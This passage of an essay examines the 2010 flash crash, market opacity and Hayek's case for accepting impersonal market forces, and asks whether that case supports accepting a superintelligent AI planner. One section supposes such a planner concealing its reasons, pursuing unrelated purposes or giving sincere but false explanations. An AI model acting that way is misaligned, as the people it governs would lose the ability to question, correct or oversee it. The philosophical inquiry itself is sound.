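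That rule was dangerous because volume can rise even when nobody new wants to buy. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 4,500 in the next. If other traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 100,000, it would try to sell 9,000. Something like this happened when high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very fast and rarely hold anything for long, bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official figures for one 14-second period, in which these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, and ended up with only about 200 more than they had at the start.

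The E-mini fell about 3% in four minutes. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares to offset them, which spread the fall to the stock market. By 2:47 the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day, 600 of them lost in five minutes. Many firms' computers stopped trading, and some orders were filled at placeholder quotes that no one had expected to trade at, so a few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. An automatic safeguard had halted E-mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says this pause gave buyers time to return. By three o'clock most shares were trading at ordinary prices again.

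Twelve days later, the staffs of the two responsible regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), issued preliminary findings. According to Compliance Week, the 151-page document reported no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, and set out six main lines of inquiry. The final findings, which the CFTC lists in its *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), are dated 30 September, 147 days after the half-hour of events they reconstruct.

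Even then people disagreed about the cause. The regulators' staff gave the large sale a central place in their explanation. The exchange's owner replied that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume, and that market sentiment was clear before the selling began. Varma (2010), in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, complained that the report had many impressive graphs and few convincing answers. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

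The fast traders' role was just as hard to settle. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, first circulated in 2010 and revised in 2014) concluded that these firms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. The published version reported that the firms' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. In 2015, almost five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged a trader working from his parents' house in London with manipulating the market. They alleged that he had placed large orders he planned to cancel, to give the false impression that many people wanted to sell. The CFTC held him significantly responsible for the imbalance of orders on the day of the crash.

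These disputes concern how much each cause contributed. Most of the sequence is clear, so calling the crash incomprehensible needs qualification. At 2:45 hardly anyone trading could have known why prices were falling. Five months later investigators could examine one small part of the financial system in detail but still could not agree on how to divide the blame. The loom repairer's loss took years, involved several continents and left no comparable record. The charges of 2015 also show that an outcome may look as if no one chose it when someone had helped cause it.

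### How much of the opacity is deliberate?

Greenspan called modern markets "unredeemably opaque" and said that no one, regulators included, could get "more than a glimpse" of how even the simplest modern financial system works. Pasquale accepts that if this were true, leaving markets alone might be the only reasonable policy, but he suspects that financial firms often keep their business obscure to avoid or confuse regulation. He uses "opacity" to mean "remediable incomprehensibility", so by that definition nothing could be unredeemably opaque.

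Pasquale describes three ways of keeping outsiders ignorant. A firm can shut them out with a barrier such as a locked door or a password. The law can require people who know something to keep quiet. A firm that has to disclose information can bury the answer in documents, for example by giving an investigator 30 million pages. An investment prospectus may refer to other documents, which refer to still others, until a careful buyer has thousands of pages to read. Pasquale found the same problem in banks' accounts five years after the 2008 crisis, when a hedge fund manager said that no major institution's financial statements gave a meaningful clue to its risks. More disclosure doesn't always help, since financiers have responded to transparency rules with more complicated transactions. Pasquale therefore wants regulators to limit complexity where it doesn't substantially improve efficiency.

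The flash crash counts against Greenspan's claim as he worded it, because regulators with legal powers and five months got much more than a glimpse. But Pasquale's objection applies to only some of what people fail to understand about markets. If every bank and mining company published all its files, investors would learn about risks that firms now hide, but not how easily each canner could switch to glass. The canner may never have written that down and may not know until the price of tin rises. Open files also would not make next Tuesday's price predictable or supply a reason for an outcome that no one chose.

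Some secrecy also lets traders profit from gathering the information that prices carry, as with the tin trader who hires an engineer. That supports short-lived secrets about things a trader has discovered, but not a bank's concealment of its own debts, the kind of secrecy that was Pasquale's main target. Defenders of the precedent argument should therefore leave deliberate concealment out of their example, since people who put up with it may simply lack the power to end it.

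Computers that trade on their own forecasts may be adding a kind of opacity that fits neither Greenspan's account nor Pasquale's. *Opaque Price Control and Algorithmic Authority in Financial Markets* (Frimpong and Mamuti, 2026) describes markets in which prices still absorb information efficiently, but people can't foresee or follow how the information becomes a price. Models find signals in large data sets, programs trade on them within moments, and the models adjust to the results. Human traders then try to interpret a price that has already moved. Frimpong and Mamuti think that even well-documented models can produce puzzling prices when they interact, so they don't attribute the opacity mainly to secrecy or to the obscurity of any single model. The fund company's rule in 2010 illustrates this well, since it fits in one sentence but few people would have guessed what it could help to cause.

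Their paper offers a theory and propositions for others to test but no data of its own, so it can't show how far the change has gone. It also makes the past look more intelligible than it was, since Hayek's tin users never knew why the price rose. Ignorance would be new among the few people whose trades first move the price. If a model sells cotton because of a faint correlation in shipping data, the fund's manager may be able to say only that the forecast fell. She no longer knows her own reasons for the trade, though traders' reasons used to be among the easier things to understand in a market.

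### When the ruler understands and the ruled do not

In all these cases nobody understands the whole market. A superintelligent planner might understand the whole economy, or at least its own decisions about it, while the people it governs do not. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) draws a similar contrast inside software companies. In the economists' standard model of unequal information, one party knows what another does not, as managers know more than shareholders, and the usual remedy is a contract or an inspection. Gogoll argues that many ethical failures in software arise differently, without anyone hiding information. A developer knows that a program keeps data for 72 hours after users delete it, but regards this as a technical detail. A manager knows who the users are and how they could be harmed, but neither of them sees the problem.

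Ignorance in a market is mostly scattered in this way. The planner's subjects would be more like the shareholders, except that they could not dismiss the planner.

| | In a market | Under a planner that understands its decisions | Under a planner that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a change reached me | Someone else often knows part of the answer | The planner knows and may not tell me | The planner can only guess |
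| A survey of the whole | No one has it | The planner may have it | No one has it |
| Detailed prediction | No one can make it | The planner can predict at least its own orders | Perhaps possible from its past behaviour |
| A reason for the outcome | There is none | There is one, and the planner knows it | The planner chose, but no one can say why |

Suppose the planner orders the loom repairer to take a job in another city. The move may be necessary, or the planner may have made a mistake or be pursuing some purpose unrelated to her or her neighbours. She can't tell which, and the planner can call the move necessary in every case. In a market, when the mill owner says that orders have fallen, she can ask the other owners, the buyers or the drivers who collect the cloth. Each knows only part of what is happening, but they don't all depend on him for their information.

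A planner that understands its decision can also withhold its reasons. There is no reason behind the loom repairer's loss in the market, so nobody wrongs her by failing to give her one. If the planner has a reason, keeping it from her is a further choice, and she can fairly object to it. This is close to the situation that worries Danaher in his case against algocracy.

Unequal knowledge is not always objectionable. Most patients are glad that their doctors know more than they do. But a patient can ask another doctor, and a medical board can examine the first one's work. If the planner far exceeds every human expert, a second opinion might have to come from another AI of similar ability, and people would need some reason to think the two were independent.

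Some participants in markets also know much more than others. Pasquale compares the present economy to a one-way mirror, in which large firms know a great deal about individuals who know little about them. A poor credit score can cost a borrower hundreds of thousands of dollars without her learning exactly how it was calculated. But many people who accept markets object to this inequality and demand disclosure, though they make no such demand when a harvest changes the price of bread. Their acceptance of markets is therefore a better precedent for accepting ignorance that everyone shares than for accepting life under someone who knows more.

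The planner might not understand itself either. It could choose very well without having an accurate account of how it does so, like an expert who recognizes a forged painting at a glance and invents the explanation afterwards. It would then share our ignorance, and the comparison with markets would fit better in one respect, since the planner could not deliberately exploit an understanding it did not have. But its explanations could be sincere and false, so asking it for reasons would help less. It would also still be giving the orders, whereas people in a market who don't understand the whole don't control it either.

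People might still learn something by studying such a planner from outside. They could compare its predictions with what happened, look for patterns in its decisions and go through its records after a disaster, as investigators did in 2010. Those investigators could demand records because the law gave them power over the traders and the exchange, and somebody would need similar power over the planner.

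## Why did Hayek think people should accept forces they do not understand?

The loom repairer can't get a full explanation of why she lost her trade, but Hayek thought she should adapt to the loss anyway. He gave his reasons in chapter XIV of *The Road to Serfdom*, written when the Labour Party wanted Britain to keep much of its wartime economic control after the war.

### The argument of 1944

Hayek thought people had come to hate the impersonal forces to which earlier generations submitted, although those forces had often frustrated earlier generations too. He saw this as part of a wider unwillingness to submit to any rule or necessity without understanding the reasons for it, which he granted was "often a commendable attitude". But he argued that in some fields nobody can fully satisfy the wish for reasons, and that people who refuse to submit without them will destroy their civilization.

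Hayek thought a complex society works only if people keep adjusting to changes whose causes are too numerous for any single mind to grasp. Someone may have to live on less, learn another occupation or give up something she used to buy. If people will not adjust until they hear the reasons, they will wait forever, and somebody will have to direct them instead. Hayek concluded that the only alternative to the market's impersonal forces was the "equally uncontrollable and therefore arbitrary power of other men". He called the refusal to yield to those forces an "incomplete and therefore erroneous rationalism", because those who refuse overlook how little anyone can know and what would replace the market.

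Hayek's "submission" was less abject than it sounds. In his main example, it meant letting one's relative wage fall, which people could still dislike. The war had drawn hundreds of thousands of people into specialized, well-paid jobs that would disappear in peacetime. Suppose a munitions worker earns £8 a week and comparable peacetime work pays £5. If her union prevents any cut, Hayek wrote, either the authorities must force some workers into other jobs, or those whom no one will employ at £8 must stay unemployed until they accept less. Inflation could hide the problem, but other wages would have to rise by 60% before £8 was an ordinary wage. She would still lose her advantage, in what Hayek called a "concealed and underhand" way. He wanted generous retraining for such workers.

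Hayek did not much mind whether people had submitted to forces they did not understand out of religious humility or an exaggerated respect for the early economists. He thought it far harder to accept such forces through reason than through awe, but he still asked his readers to do so. He wanted them to understand why nobody could explain each change to them, and to accept the changes on that basis.

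Hayek's case combines an argument about knowledge with an argument about power. The first is that coordination must take account of facts no individual can survey. This would support a machine that used those facts better than prices do, and people who insisted on understanding the machine's orders would be guilty of the same incomplete rationalism. The second is that the alternative to the market is worse because it puts people at the mercy of other people. This would count even against a director who knew every fact in the economy, since he would still control everyone else's work. Defenders of the precedent argument can use what Hayek said about knowledge, but what he said about power is an obstacle to them, at least if an AI ruler counts as one of his "other men".

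Hayek also exaggerated when he called arbitrary power the only alternative. Besides retraining, he endorses a guaranteed minimum in the same chapter, and in a footnote he recommends removing wartime controls gradually, perhaps over several years. None of these measures requires someone to direct the whole economy. A government can therefore avoid his dilemma by moderating the market's effects instead of replacing the market altogether.

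### The director who cannot explain

In the same passage, Hayek conceded that the director of a completely planned society could not fully explain to a worker why she must change jobs or accept different pay "without explaining and vindicating his whole plan", and that only a few people could follow such an explanation.

Suppose the director moves the loom repairer to a hospital laundry in another city. She asks why the laundry needs her more than the mill does, and he answers that the plan allots less cotton to weaving this year. Cotton is short because the foreign currency that would have paid for it is going to fertilizer, and the amount of fertilizer depends on what he expects from the harvest and the railways. She may also ask why he chose her and not the mechanic at the next mill, and the answer depends on everything else that mechanic could be doing. Each reason depends on another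 allocation, so a complete answer would have to include them all.

Both systems are therefore opaque. Like the mill owner, the director can give her a true reason but not the full explanation. Hayek could not, and did not, object to planning because it is opaque. By calling the director's power "equally uncontrollable", he admitted that people do not control the market either. If only the director's power is arbitrary, something other than the missing explanation must make it so. This is presumably the fact that a person is choosing, which is central to Hayek's views on coercion and social justice.

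This passage supports the modest conclusion of the precedent argument more than any other in Hayek's work, but it does not support the strong one. Once opacity no longer distinguishes the market from the planner, Hayek's only remaining argument against planning is his warning about arbitrary power.

### Rules that nobody designed

Hayek defended unthinking reliance more cheerfully in his 1945 essay. He quoted the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who rejected the familiar advice that we should always think about what we are doing. Whitehead wrote that civilization advances as we increase the number of "important operations which we can perform without thinking about them".

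Hayek acknowledged that Whitehead's remark came from "another connection". Whitehead was writing about mathematical notation, where the point is easy to accept. A child can multiply 47 by 86 on paper without knowing why the method works, but her teacher can show her why, and anyone who distrusts the answer can check it another way. Relying on something that nobody can fully understand is riskier than using a method that someone understands, and people need some other assurance that it works.

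Hayek found that assurance in the past success of the habits and institutions on which people had built their practices. In his account, people had stumbled upon the price system without understanding it and were still far from making the best use of it. He claimed that nobody had yet designed an alternative that kept certain features valued even by the market's fiercest critics, particularly people's freedom to choose their pursuits and so use their own knowledge and skill. He denied claiming that the price system was the one best suited to modern civilization, so his argument leaves room for a better system that preserves this freedom.

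Hayek later developed the point about successful habits into a theory of cultural selection. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, whose first volume appeared in 1973, he argued that rules of conduct spread because groups that followed them were more successful and displaced others. The members did not need to know why the rules worked, or even be able to state them. He compared the rules to knives and hammers, which took their form because it proved useful in many situations, not because they were meant for a particular job.

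*F. A. Hayek's Thinking in the Light of Evolutionary Science* (Perote-Peña, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of rules in this theory. Genetic evolution gave people instincts suited to small groups, cultural selection gave them rules for dealing with large numbers of strangers, and reasoning supplied the rest. Rules for dealing with strangers could spread through war or imitation, and the people who imitated them often did not know why the rules were valuable. If this is right, the loom repairer's respect for property and contract rests on the experience of many generations, though nobody has a record of that experience.

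Vanberg (1986), in *Spontaneous Market Order and Social Rules*, challenged the theory by arguing that a rule can benefit a group and still leave the individuals who follow it worse off. *Was Hayek Right About Group Selection After All?* (Zywicki, 2000) quotes this objection at length. Suppose a town's merchants are known for keeping their promises, which brings each of them trade worth 10. Keeping promises costs an honest merchant 3, leaving her with 7, while a merchant who secretly breaks his promises keeps the full 10. In the next town nobody trusts anybody, and everyone makes 2. The honest town does far better than its neighbour, but the cheat does best within it. If people copy whoever is doing best, cheating will spread and the town will lose its reputation.

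Zywicki replies that whether free riders win is an empirical question that depends on how much the group gains, how the practice spreads and how well the group restrains cheats. He cites an experiment with laying hens. Farmers used to breed from the individual hens that laid the most eggs, but some of those hens outproduced the others by bullying them, which made the others lay fewer. When researchers bred from the most productive cages instead, annual egg production rose by 160% in six generations, and the hens became less aggressive. So selection between groups can work, but in this case researchers sorted the hens into cages and chose which cages would reproduce, whereas nobody did that for human societies.

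Perote-Peña thinks newer evidence largely vindicates Hayek, including experiments in which people are generous to strangers who cannot repay them. But Vanberg (2019), in *Cultural evolution, group selection and downward causation*, argues that the theory can explain behavior only if some mechanism turns the group's advantage into incentives for individuals. In the honest town, a fine of 5 would do this, because a cheat who paid it would keep only 5, less than an honest person makes. Someone would then have to set up a court, perhaps by a deliberate decision. Vanberg had pointed out in 1986 that there is no "market as such", only markets within particular rules, some informal and some enforced by a state. People who trust a market are therefore partly trusting legislation.

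### Is survival a reason for trust?

If Hayek was right about how rules spread, markets have a long record of survival that a superintelligent planner would lack. This record may be what entitles people to trust markets without understanding them.

Survival alone is weak evidence of merit, since slavery lasted for thousands of years. *The Evolution of the Market* notes that replicating successfully is not an adequate reason for leaving something alone. Carl Menger, who founded the Austrian school of economics that Hayek belonged to, judged laws by their usefulness rather than their origin. Econlib's *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* quotes his remark that the common law had "often enough" harmed the common good and that legislation had just as often improved it. Perote-Peña, who defends the theory, warns that it can legitimize inherited traditions in a way that would justify conservatism.

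Hayek said in 1973 that the theory of evolution provides no basis for a prescriptive ethics. *The Fatal Conceit* (1988) attributes virtually all the benefits of civilization to tradition, but adds that these benefits "in no way 'justify' the burden" of following it, and dismisses the demand for justification because no moral code could meet it. That passage needs some caution because it may owe something to the book's editor, the philosopher William Bartley, whose own work is cited in the discussion of justification. Wikipedia's *The Fatal Conceit* reports that Bruce Caldwell has questioned how much of the book Bartley wrote.

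In the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1976), Hayek acknowledged another limit, that rules produced by social evolution may prevent frequent minor disturbances but not rare causes of total disruption. If a disaster has a 1-in-500 chance of happening in any year, the chance that it does not happen in 200 years is 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 67%. An institution can therefore last two centuries and look thoroughly tested without having faced that disaster.

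A long record is still useful because it shows how an arrangement copes with many conditions no one would have thought to test. A planner could start building one by running a single town or industry, though success there might not carry over to a whole economy. Hayek's kind of test also needs several groups living under different rules, so that the less successful can copy the more successful. If one planner ran every economy, there would be no other group for comparison. The test also requires societies with bad rules to suffer for them. *The Evolution of Order and the Role of the Individual* argues that people should evaluate proposed rules by reason partly to spare society this "very harmful hard test". The lack of a record is therefore a good reason not to trust a planner quickly, but it need not be a permanent objection.

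### Polanyi's objection

Karl Polanyi, a Vienna-born critic of the market economy, disputed the market's long record in *The Great Transformation*, also published in 1944. He accepted that markets for goods are ancient. But he argued that an economy where most people's livelihoods depend on self-regulating markets for labour and land was new in the nineteenth century, and that the British state had deliberately helped to create it. If so, the part of the market that put the loom repairer out of work has a much shorter history than trade in cotton or tin.

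Polanyi also denied that labour is a commodity like any other. A merchant can store tin until the price recovers, but the loom repairer can't store her working years, and if she moves to find work she leaves her neighbours and perhaps her parents behind. He therefore saw resistance to market forces as society protecting itself. Factory laws, trade unions and social insurance appeared in countries with very different governments, without any common plan, because unregulated markets were damaging things people's lives depended on.

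Hayek thought people who resisted market forces had failed to follow their reasoning to its end. If Polanyi is right, they may have understood enough to object. The loom repairer does not need a theory of prices to see what happens to her town when the mills close. Polanyi's history also complicates Hayek's argument from cultural selection. If practices that spread without an overall design deserve some trust, so does the habit of protecting workers from the market, which by Polanyi's account spread in the same way.

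Hayek could answer that protecting one group often harms another. When a trade keeps newcomers out to defend its wages, the newcomers bear the loss, and he insisted that no group should keep such privileges once everyone had a secure minimum. This is a good objection to closed trades but a weak one to social insurance, which can support the loom repairer while falling wages still discourage others from taking up her trade. Polanyi shows that people can have good reasons to resist market forces, but he does not show that they could manage without prices. Nor does his argument favour a planner, since people who need protection from the labour market may also need it from an authority that can order them to move.

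### Changing one rule at a time

Some critics conclude that Hayek leaves people nothing to do but accept what they inherit. *The Current Evidence for Hayek's Cultural Group Selection Theory* (2010) cites one who called the theory "fatalistic" because its best advice would be to "wait and see". In *Hayek and the Forces of History*, the economist James Buchanan asks whether people must stay "quiescent" in the face of cultural evolution.

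Hayek replied that people may criticize any inherited rule, but not all of them together. In what he called immanent criticism, they judge one rule by whether it fits with others they leave unquestioned for the time being. Rules fit together, in his sense, if they let different people carry out their plans without conflict. He imagined a society whose customs allow water draining from one person's land to damage a neighbour's. One landowner decides to stop his water from doing this. Because his neighbours can now rely on their fields staying dry, the new practice upsets fewer plans than the old one, and eventually others adopt it. *The Fatal Conceit* gives copyright and patents as modern examples of rules that may need such repairs. Hayek adds there that a free person will insist on the right to examine and reject any tradition, but could not live among other people without accepting countless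 traditions unexamined.

This only partly answers the charge of fatalism. Buchanan thought Hayek allowed such repairs somewhat grudgingly. *The Evolution of Order and the Role of the Individual* also objects that Hayek's test is very general. A law requiring a month's notice before a mill closes and a law requiring six months might both pass it, so legislators would need some other way to choose between them.

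Still, the reply limits what the loom repairer has to accept. She must accept that her skill is worth less, but she can campaign for longer notice or better redundancy pay, because people can discuss and change such rules separately. The director's plan is harder to change piece by piece. If she refuses the job at the laundry, he must send another mechanic, then find someone to replace that mechanic, and so on. To prove that he should have left her where she was, she would have to show that another arrangement of all these people was better, which would require understanding the plan he could not explain to her.

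## Does it matter that no one chose the outcome?

Neither the director of a planned economy nor the owner of the mill can fully explain to the loom repairer why she lost out. Hayek still thought she would be much worse off under the director, because the director decides what happens to her and nobody in the market does. He judged her freedom, the justice of her loss and the impartiality of the laws she lives under partly by whether she was subject to a ruling will, meaning an agent that chooses outcomes for other people and has the power to impose them. If he was right, people have a reason to accept the market that does not apply to a planner.

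### Coercion needs another person's will

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek defined coercion as control of a person's circumstances by someone else, so that the person must serve the other's purposes instead of their own. By this definition, a gang coerces a farmer if it drives her off her land by threatening to burn down her house, but a flood that drives her off does not. The victim of coercion still makes a choice. A robber who tells a shopkeeper to open the safe or die leaves her two options, but he has made opening the safe the less painful one. If he grabbed her hand and used it to turn the dial, she would not be acting at all. Hayek thought such violence was just as bad as coercion, but he distinguished between them.

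For Hayek, coercion requires both a threat of harm and an intention to make someone behave in a particular way. A student who borrows the only library copy of a book may upset other people's plans, but he doesn't coerce them, because he isn't trying to make them do anything. Hayek thought intention mattered because most of what people want takes several steps, which they can choose only if they can predict some of what will happen. The weather is often unpredictable, but it doesn't change in order to defeat anyone's plans, whereas someone who controls the facts on which another person's plans depend can change them whenever he dislikes what she is doing.

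Owning something that others want doesn't usually give a person this kind of control. A famous artist who will paint a portrait only for an enormous fee coerces no one, since people can live without the portrait. But suppose settlers have moved to an oasis expecting to buy water at a reasonable price, and then the only other spring dries up. The owner of the remaining spring can make them do whatever he likes. Hayek called this a clear case of coercion. He thought the best way to prevent it was probably to make such a monopolist treat all customers alike. The owner could still charge everyone a high price, but he couldn't sell water cheaply to families who obeyed him and refuse it to the rest.

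Hayek's test for coercion was whether a service is crucial to a person's existence or to preserving what that person most values. Liberty Fund's *Hamowy's Critique of Hayek's Concept of Freedom* applies this test to a guest who cares intensely about social prestige and whose host will invite him only if he washes the silver and china afterwards. The test makes this ordinary bargain coercive. An essay from the Mises Institute argues that even the owner of the spring coerces nobody, because he only refuses an exchange. Hayek could meet Hamowy's objection by limiting the test to what people need to survive. The Mises Institute objection is less appealing, because it implies that a man who can make a whole village obey him by withholding water leaves the villagers as free as before.

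Hayek's remarks about wages create a harder problem. He wrote that nobody coerces a man who takes an unpleasant, badly paid job to save his family from starving, even if only one employer will have him, as long as nobody caused his predicament to control him. But nobody dried up the second spring to control the settlers either. If the owner of the spring can coerce them by exploiting a need he did not create, it is hard to see why the only employer could not do the same.

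Hayek accepted that employers can sometimes coerce. When unemployment is high, an employer can threaten to dismiss people unless they do things that were never part of the job, and the manager of a mining town can tyrannize a man he dislikes. Hayek thought such conditions were rare in a prosperous, competitive society. But he argued that under full socialism, where the state is the only employer, everybody would be in much the same position as the people in the mining town. He quoted Leon Trotsky, the exiled Soviet leader, who had concluded that opposition in such a country means "death by slow starvation".

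On this account, people are protected by having somewhere else to go. Hayek thought a person could be free with almost no property, as long as many different people owned the things she needed. He argued in *The Road to Serfdom* that a state which takes over all property gains a power that nobody had before. If fifty people each own a mill, any of them can dismiss the loom repairer, but none can keep her out of the trade. An authority that took over all fifty mills could keep her out.

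By Hayek's definition, then, nobody coerced the loom repairer when her trade disappeared. But if the closures leave only one employer in town, that employer may be able to coerce her, even though no one chose that outcome.

### Pettit on markets and masters

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. A person is dominated when they are subject to a power that can interfere with them at its discretion, whether or not it does. His usual example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never threaten or punish anyone, but he could start tomorrow, so the slave has to keep him in a good mood. Pettit considers the master's power to interfere enough to make the slave unfree.

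*Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013) describes a dispute among political philosophers about whether this definition condemns markets because employers and rich customers can always take their money elsewhere. Gerald Gaus suggested that if the mere potential to interfere is enough for domination, republicans (philosophers who share Pettit's idea of freedom) must oppose market competition and the inequality it often produces. Richard Dagger replied that free exchange helps people to govern themselves. Pettit cited Adam Smith's belief that markets could reduce dependency and domination. A servant who works for one lord depends on his goodwill, but a shoemaker with 200 equally good customers loses only 0.5% of her trade if one takes offence.

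Hayek had noticed the same advantage. People who sell to strangers for their own profit care little what the strangers do with their purchases. If bakers sold bread only to people whose aims they approved of, anyone who wanted bread would have to worry about what bakers thought of their aims.

In "Freedom in the Market" (2006), Pettit concluded that taking part in a market poses no particular threat to freedom as he understands it. He compared a system of property to the natural environment, to the extent that the system is the unintended result of many people adjusting to one another. Like a mountain range, such a system can leave a person with few options without making anyone her master. This is close to Hayek's view of the loom repairer.

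Hayek and Pettit differ about what happens before anybody makes a threat. If a mill foreman starts asking two mechanics for unpaid favours, the one with a year's savings can walk out, but the one with only two weeks' savings probably can't. Nothing is wrong under Hayek's definition until the foreman threatens her. Pettit would object to her dependence on the foreman even if he were considerate, and would want the law or a public income to reduce it. Pettit also thinks that a law doesn't dominate the people who jointly control it, whereas Hayek thought that every enforced law restricts freedom to some degree and must be justified by the greater coercion it prevents. So Pettit can support much more market regulation on grounds of freedom, as long as citizens control the regulators.

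### Can prices dominate people?

In *Marx's Inferno* (2017), William Clare Roberts argues that people can be dominated without having a master. He reads Karl Marx as a critic of impersonal domination, in which people are subject to the combined decisions of everyone else in the market. Suppose a competitor of the loom repairer's mill cuts its prices by 10%. The mill's owner would like to keep his older workers, but his customers will leave unless he cuts his costs too. He and his workers have to adjust to the market price, and no one is accountable for that price or able to exempt him from it.

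This isn't domination on Pettit's definition, because the mill owner's livelihood depends on a price, and nobody can decide to spare him or ruin him. But Roberts can still object, without calling it domination, that people's livelihoods may depend on the changing tastes of strangers and that they have no say in the matter.

The two kinds of dependence are still worth distinguishing, because a lord's servant can improve her position by flattering him, informing on the other servants or hiding what she thinks, while flattery has no effect on the price of cotton. Hayek expected this difference to change the whole character of a planned society, because people who wanted to get ahead would try to influence the authority instead of preparing for circumstances that nobody controls. Many people in a market also have to please someone, as waiters and salesmen do, but most of them can get by without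 any one customer.

Roberts's criticism, like Hussain's, casts doubt on the premise that markets are acceptable, but it does not support a planner that people could not control.

### The police behind the price

The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale attacked the idea of an uncoercive market in "Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State" (1923). When the mill closes, the loom repairer knows how to run its idle looms, but the police will remove her if she goes in and starts weaving. The owner can let her use them, refuse, or ask for something in return for permission. Shop owners have the same power over their food. She needs wages partly because officials will stop her from using things that belong to other people.

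Hale thought that owners and workers coerce each other. Workers put pressure on the owner by withholding their labour, which the law also protects their right to do, and the wage depends on how much each side can make the other suffer. Legislators affect how much pressure each side can apply when they write the laws on property, strikes and contracts. If unemployment insurance pays £3 a week, the loom repairer can refuse a job that pays £2. Without the insurance, she may have to take it. Legislators therefore help to determine what wage she will accept, even though none of them set it.

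Hayek acknowledged that the state coerces, and listed its threats of punishment alongside the demands of gangsters and blackmailers. But he argued that threats attached to general rules do much less harm, because people know the rules in advance and can plan around them. A law against entering other people's mills limits where the loom repairer may work, but doesn't require her to work in any particular place. He also argued that there would be far more coercion without recognized property, because people could not count on keeping control of anything.

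This is a good answer to someone who wants to abolish property, but Hale's point is narrower. Many different laws of property and contract would satisfy Hayek's requirement of generality, and they would leave the loom repairer in very different bargaining positions. Somebody chooses among these laws, or chooses to leave the existing ones alone. So although nobody chose her loss, it is an exaggeration to say that her position doesn't depend on anybody's will.

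### Can an unchosen outcome be unjust?

*The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), the second volume of Hayek's *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, deals with the complaint that markets reward people unjustly. Hayek argued that strictly speaking only human conduct can be just or unjust. If a hillside collapses and buries a house, the owners have suffered a misfortune, but not an injustice unless someone acted unjustly, such as an inspector who took a bribe to ignore the cracks. Market incomes result from many people's actions combined, and nobody intended or foresaw that one particular person would have much and another little. Hayek wrote that when people call such an outcome unjust, there is no answer to the question of who has been unjust. He therefore thought that "social justice" had no more meaning than "a moral stone" when applied to the results of a free market.

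Hayek compared the market to a game of skill and chance. If five people play cards honestly and one of them wins all evening, the other four can't complain of injustice, though they could if the winner had marked the cards. Justice in a market likewise requires that people avoid fraud and violence. It doesn't require that the most deserving do best, and Hayek thought it a misfortune that popular defenders of free enterprise had claimed that the most deserving do. A man who supplies matches to millions may earn $200,000 a year while someone who gives a few thousand people great wisdom or pleasure earns $20,000. The match supplier earns more because more people pay him and their payments add up to a larger total, not because matches are worth more "to society".

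Hayek then conceded that a market's distribution of benefits and burdens would often be very unjust if someone had deliberately chosen it. Suppose the loom repairer's income falls from £30,000 to £12,000 while the bus driver next door goes on earning £28,000. In a market, on Hayek's view, nobody owes her a justification for the difference. An authority that had set the two incomes would owe her one, and "that is what the market would have paid" might not be good enough. This matters for the precedent argument because a planner could copy the market's results exactly and still commit an injustice that the market did not.

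If the planner paid everyone according to some fair principle, it would have to assign the work, because such wages could no longer guide people from one trade to another, as Hayek warned in 1944. It would assign jobs on grounds of efficiency, so even if it rewarded everyone by the same rule, some people would have to work in sewers and others in orchards. Hayek also thought that people who demand a just distribution fail to ask first whether anyone has a moral duty to submit to an authority powerful enough to provide it.

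### Responsibility for the rules

Hayek wrote that calling a state of affairs unjust makes sense only if we hold someone responsible for bringing it about "or allowing it to come about". His critics can appeal to the second part of this definition, because people allow many things that they didn't intend.

Raymond Plant, a political philosopher and Labour peer, based his criticism of Hayek on this kind of responsibility. He argued that although nobody intends what happens to individuals in a market, people can foresee what will happen to groups, in particular that those who start with the least are likely to end up with the least. If citizens foresee this and could change it, they are responsible for letting it happen.

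Suppose a parliament is about to remove a tariff on foreign cloth, and its advisers estimate that 3,000 of the country's 10,000 textile workers will lose their jobs. The members don't want anyone to lose a job and can't say who will. In other cases this would be a poor excuse. A factory owner who knows his chimney will make about five people a year seriously ill cannot defend himself by saying he doesn't know their names.

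Hayek could answer that the factory owner has an acceptable way to prevent the harm, whereas a parliament could guarantee everyone's position only by directing their work. He held that people can have a duty to bring about a state of affairs only if there is a just way to do it. This limit on responsibility is reasonable and may apply to the loss of the jobs, but it doesn't apply to what happens to the workers afterwards, because parliament could pay for retraining and a minimum income without telling anyone where to work. Hayek had supported both in 1944. Plant's argument therefore shows at least that citizens are partly responsible if people who lose their trades get no help, even if no one is responsible for the loom repairer in particular losing hers.

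Hayek also limited his claim to what he called a genuine market order. He conceded that in most countries, which have mixed economies with heavy government intervention, inequalities do result from somebody's decision to a very small extent. His argument therefore doesn't fully defend the economies people live in.

The philosopher John Rawls had argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that natural facts are neither just nor unjust, but that institutions can be just or unjust in how they deal with them. Nobody commits an injustice when a child is born deaf, but a school system that offers her only lessons she can't hear may well be unjust, even though no teacher set out to exclude her.

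Hayek wrote in the preface to *The Mirage of Social Justice* that the differences between himself and Rawls seemed "more verbal than substantial". They did agree that justice concerns general rules and not the share that falls to each named person. But two people can agree about that and still choose very different rules. Imagine a country with three groups of equal size and two possible sets of rules, which lead to these average incomes:

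| | Best-off group | Middle group | Worst-off group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules A | £90,000 | £60,000 | £15,000 | £55,000 |
| Rules B | £70,000 | £50,000 | £30,000 | £50,000 |

Hayek defended the market's rules as improving the prospects of "all or most", and most people do better under A. Rawls held that economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, which favours B. Neither set of rules determines which person will end up in which group, so nobody chooses the loom repairer's place in the table. Yet the people who pick A over B choose to leave the worst-off group with half the income it would have under B, and it is reasonable to ask them to defend that choice.

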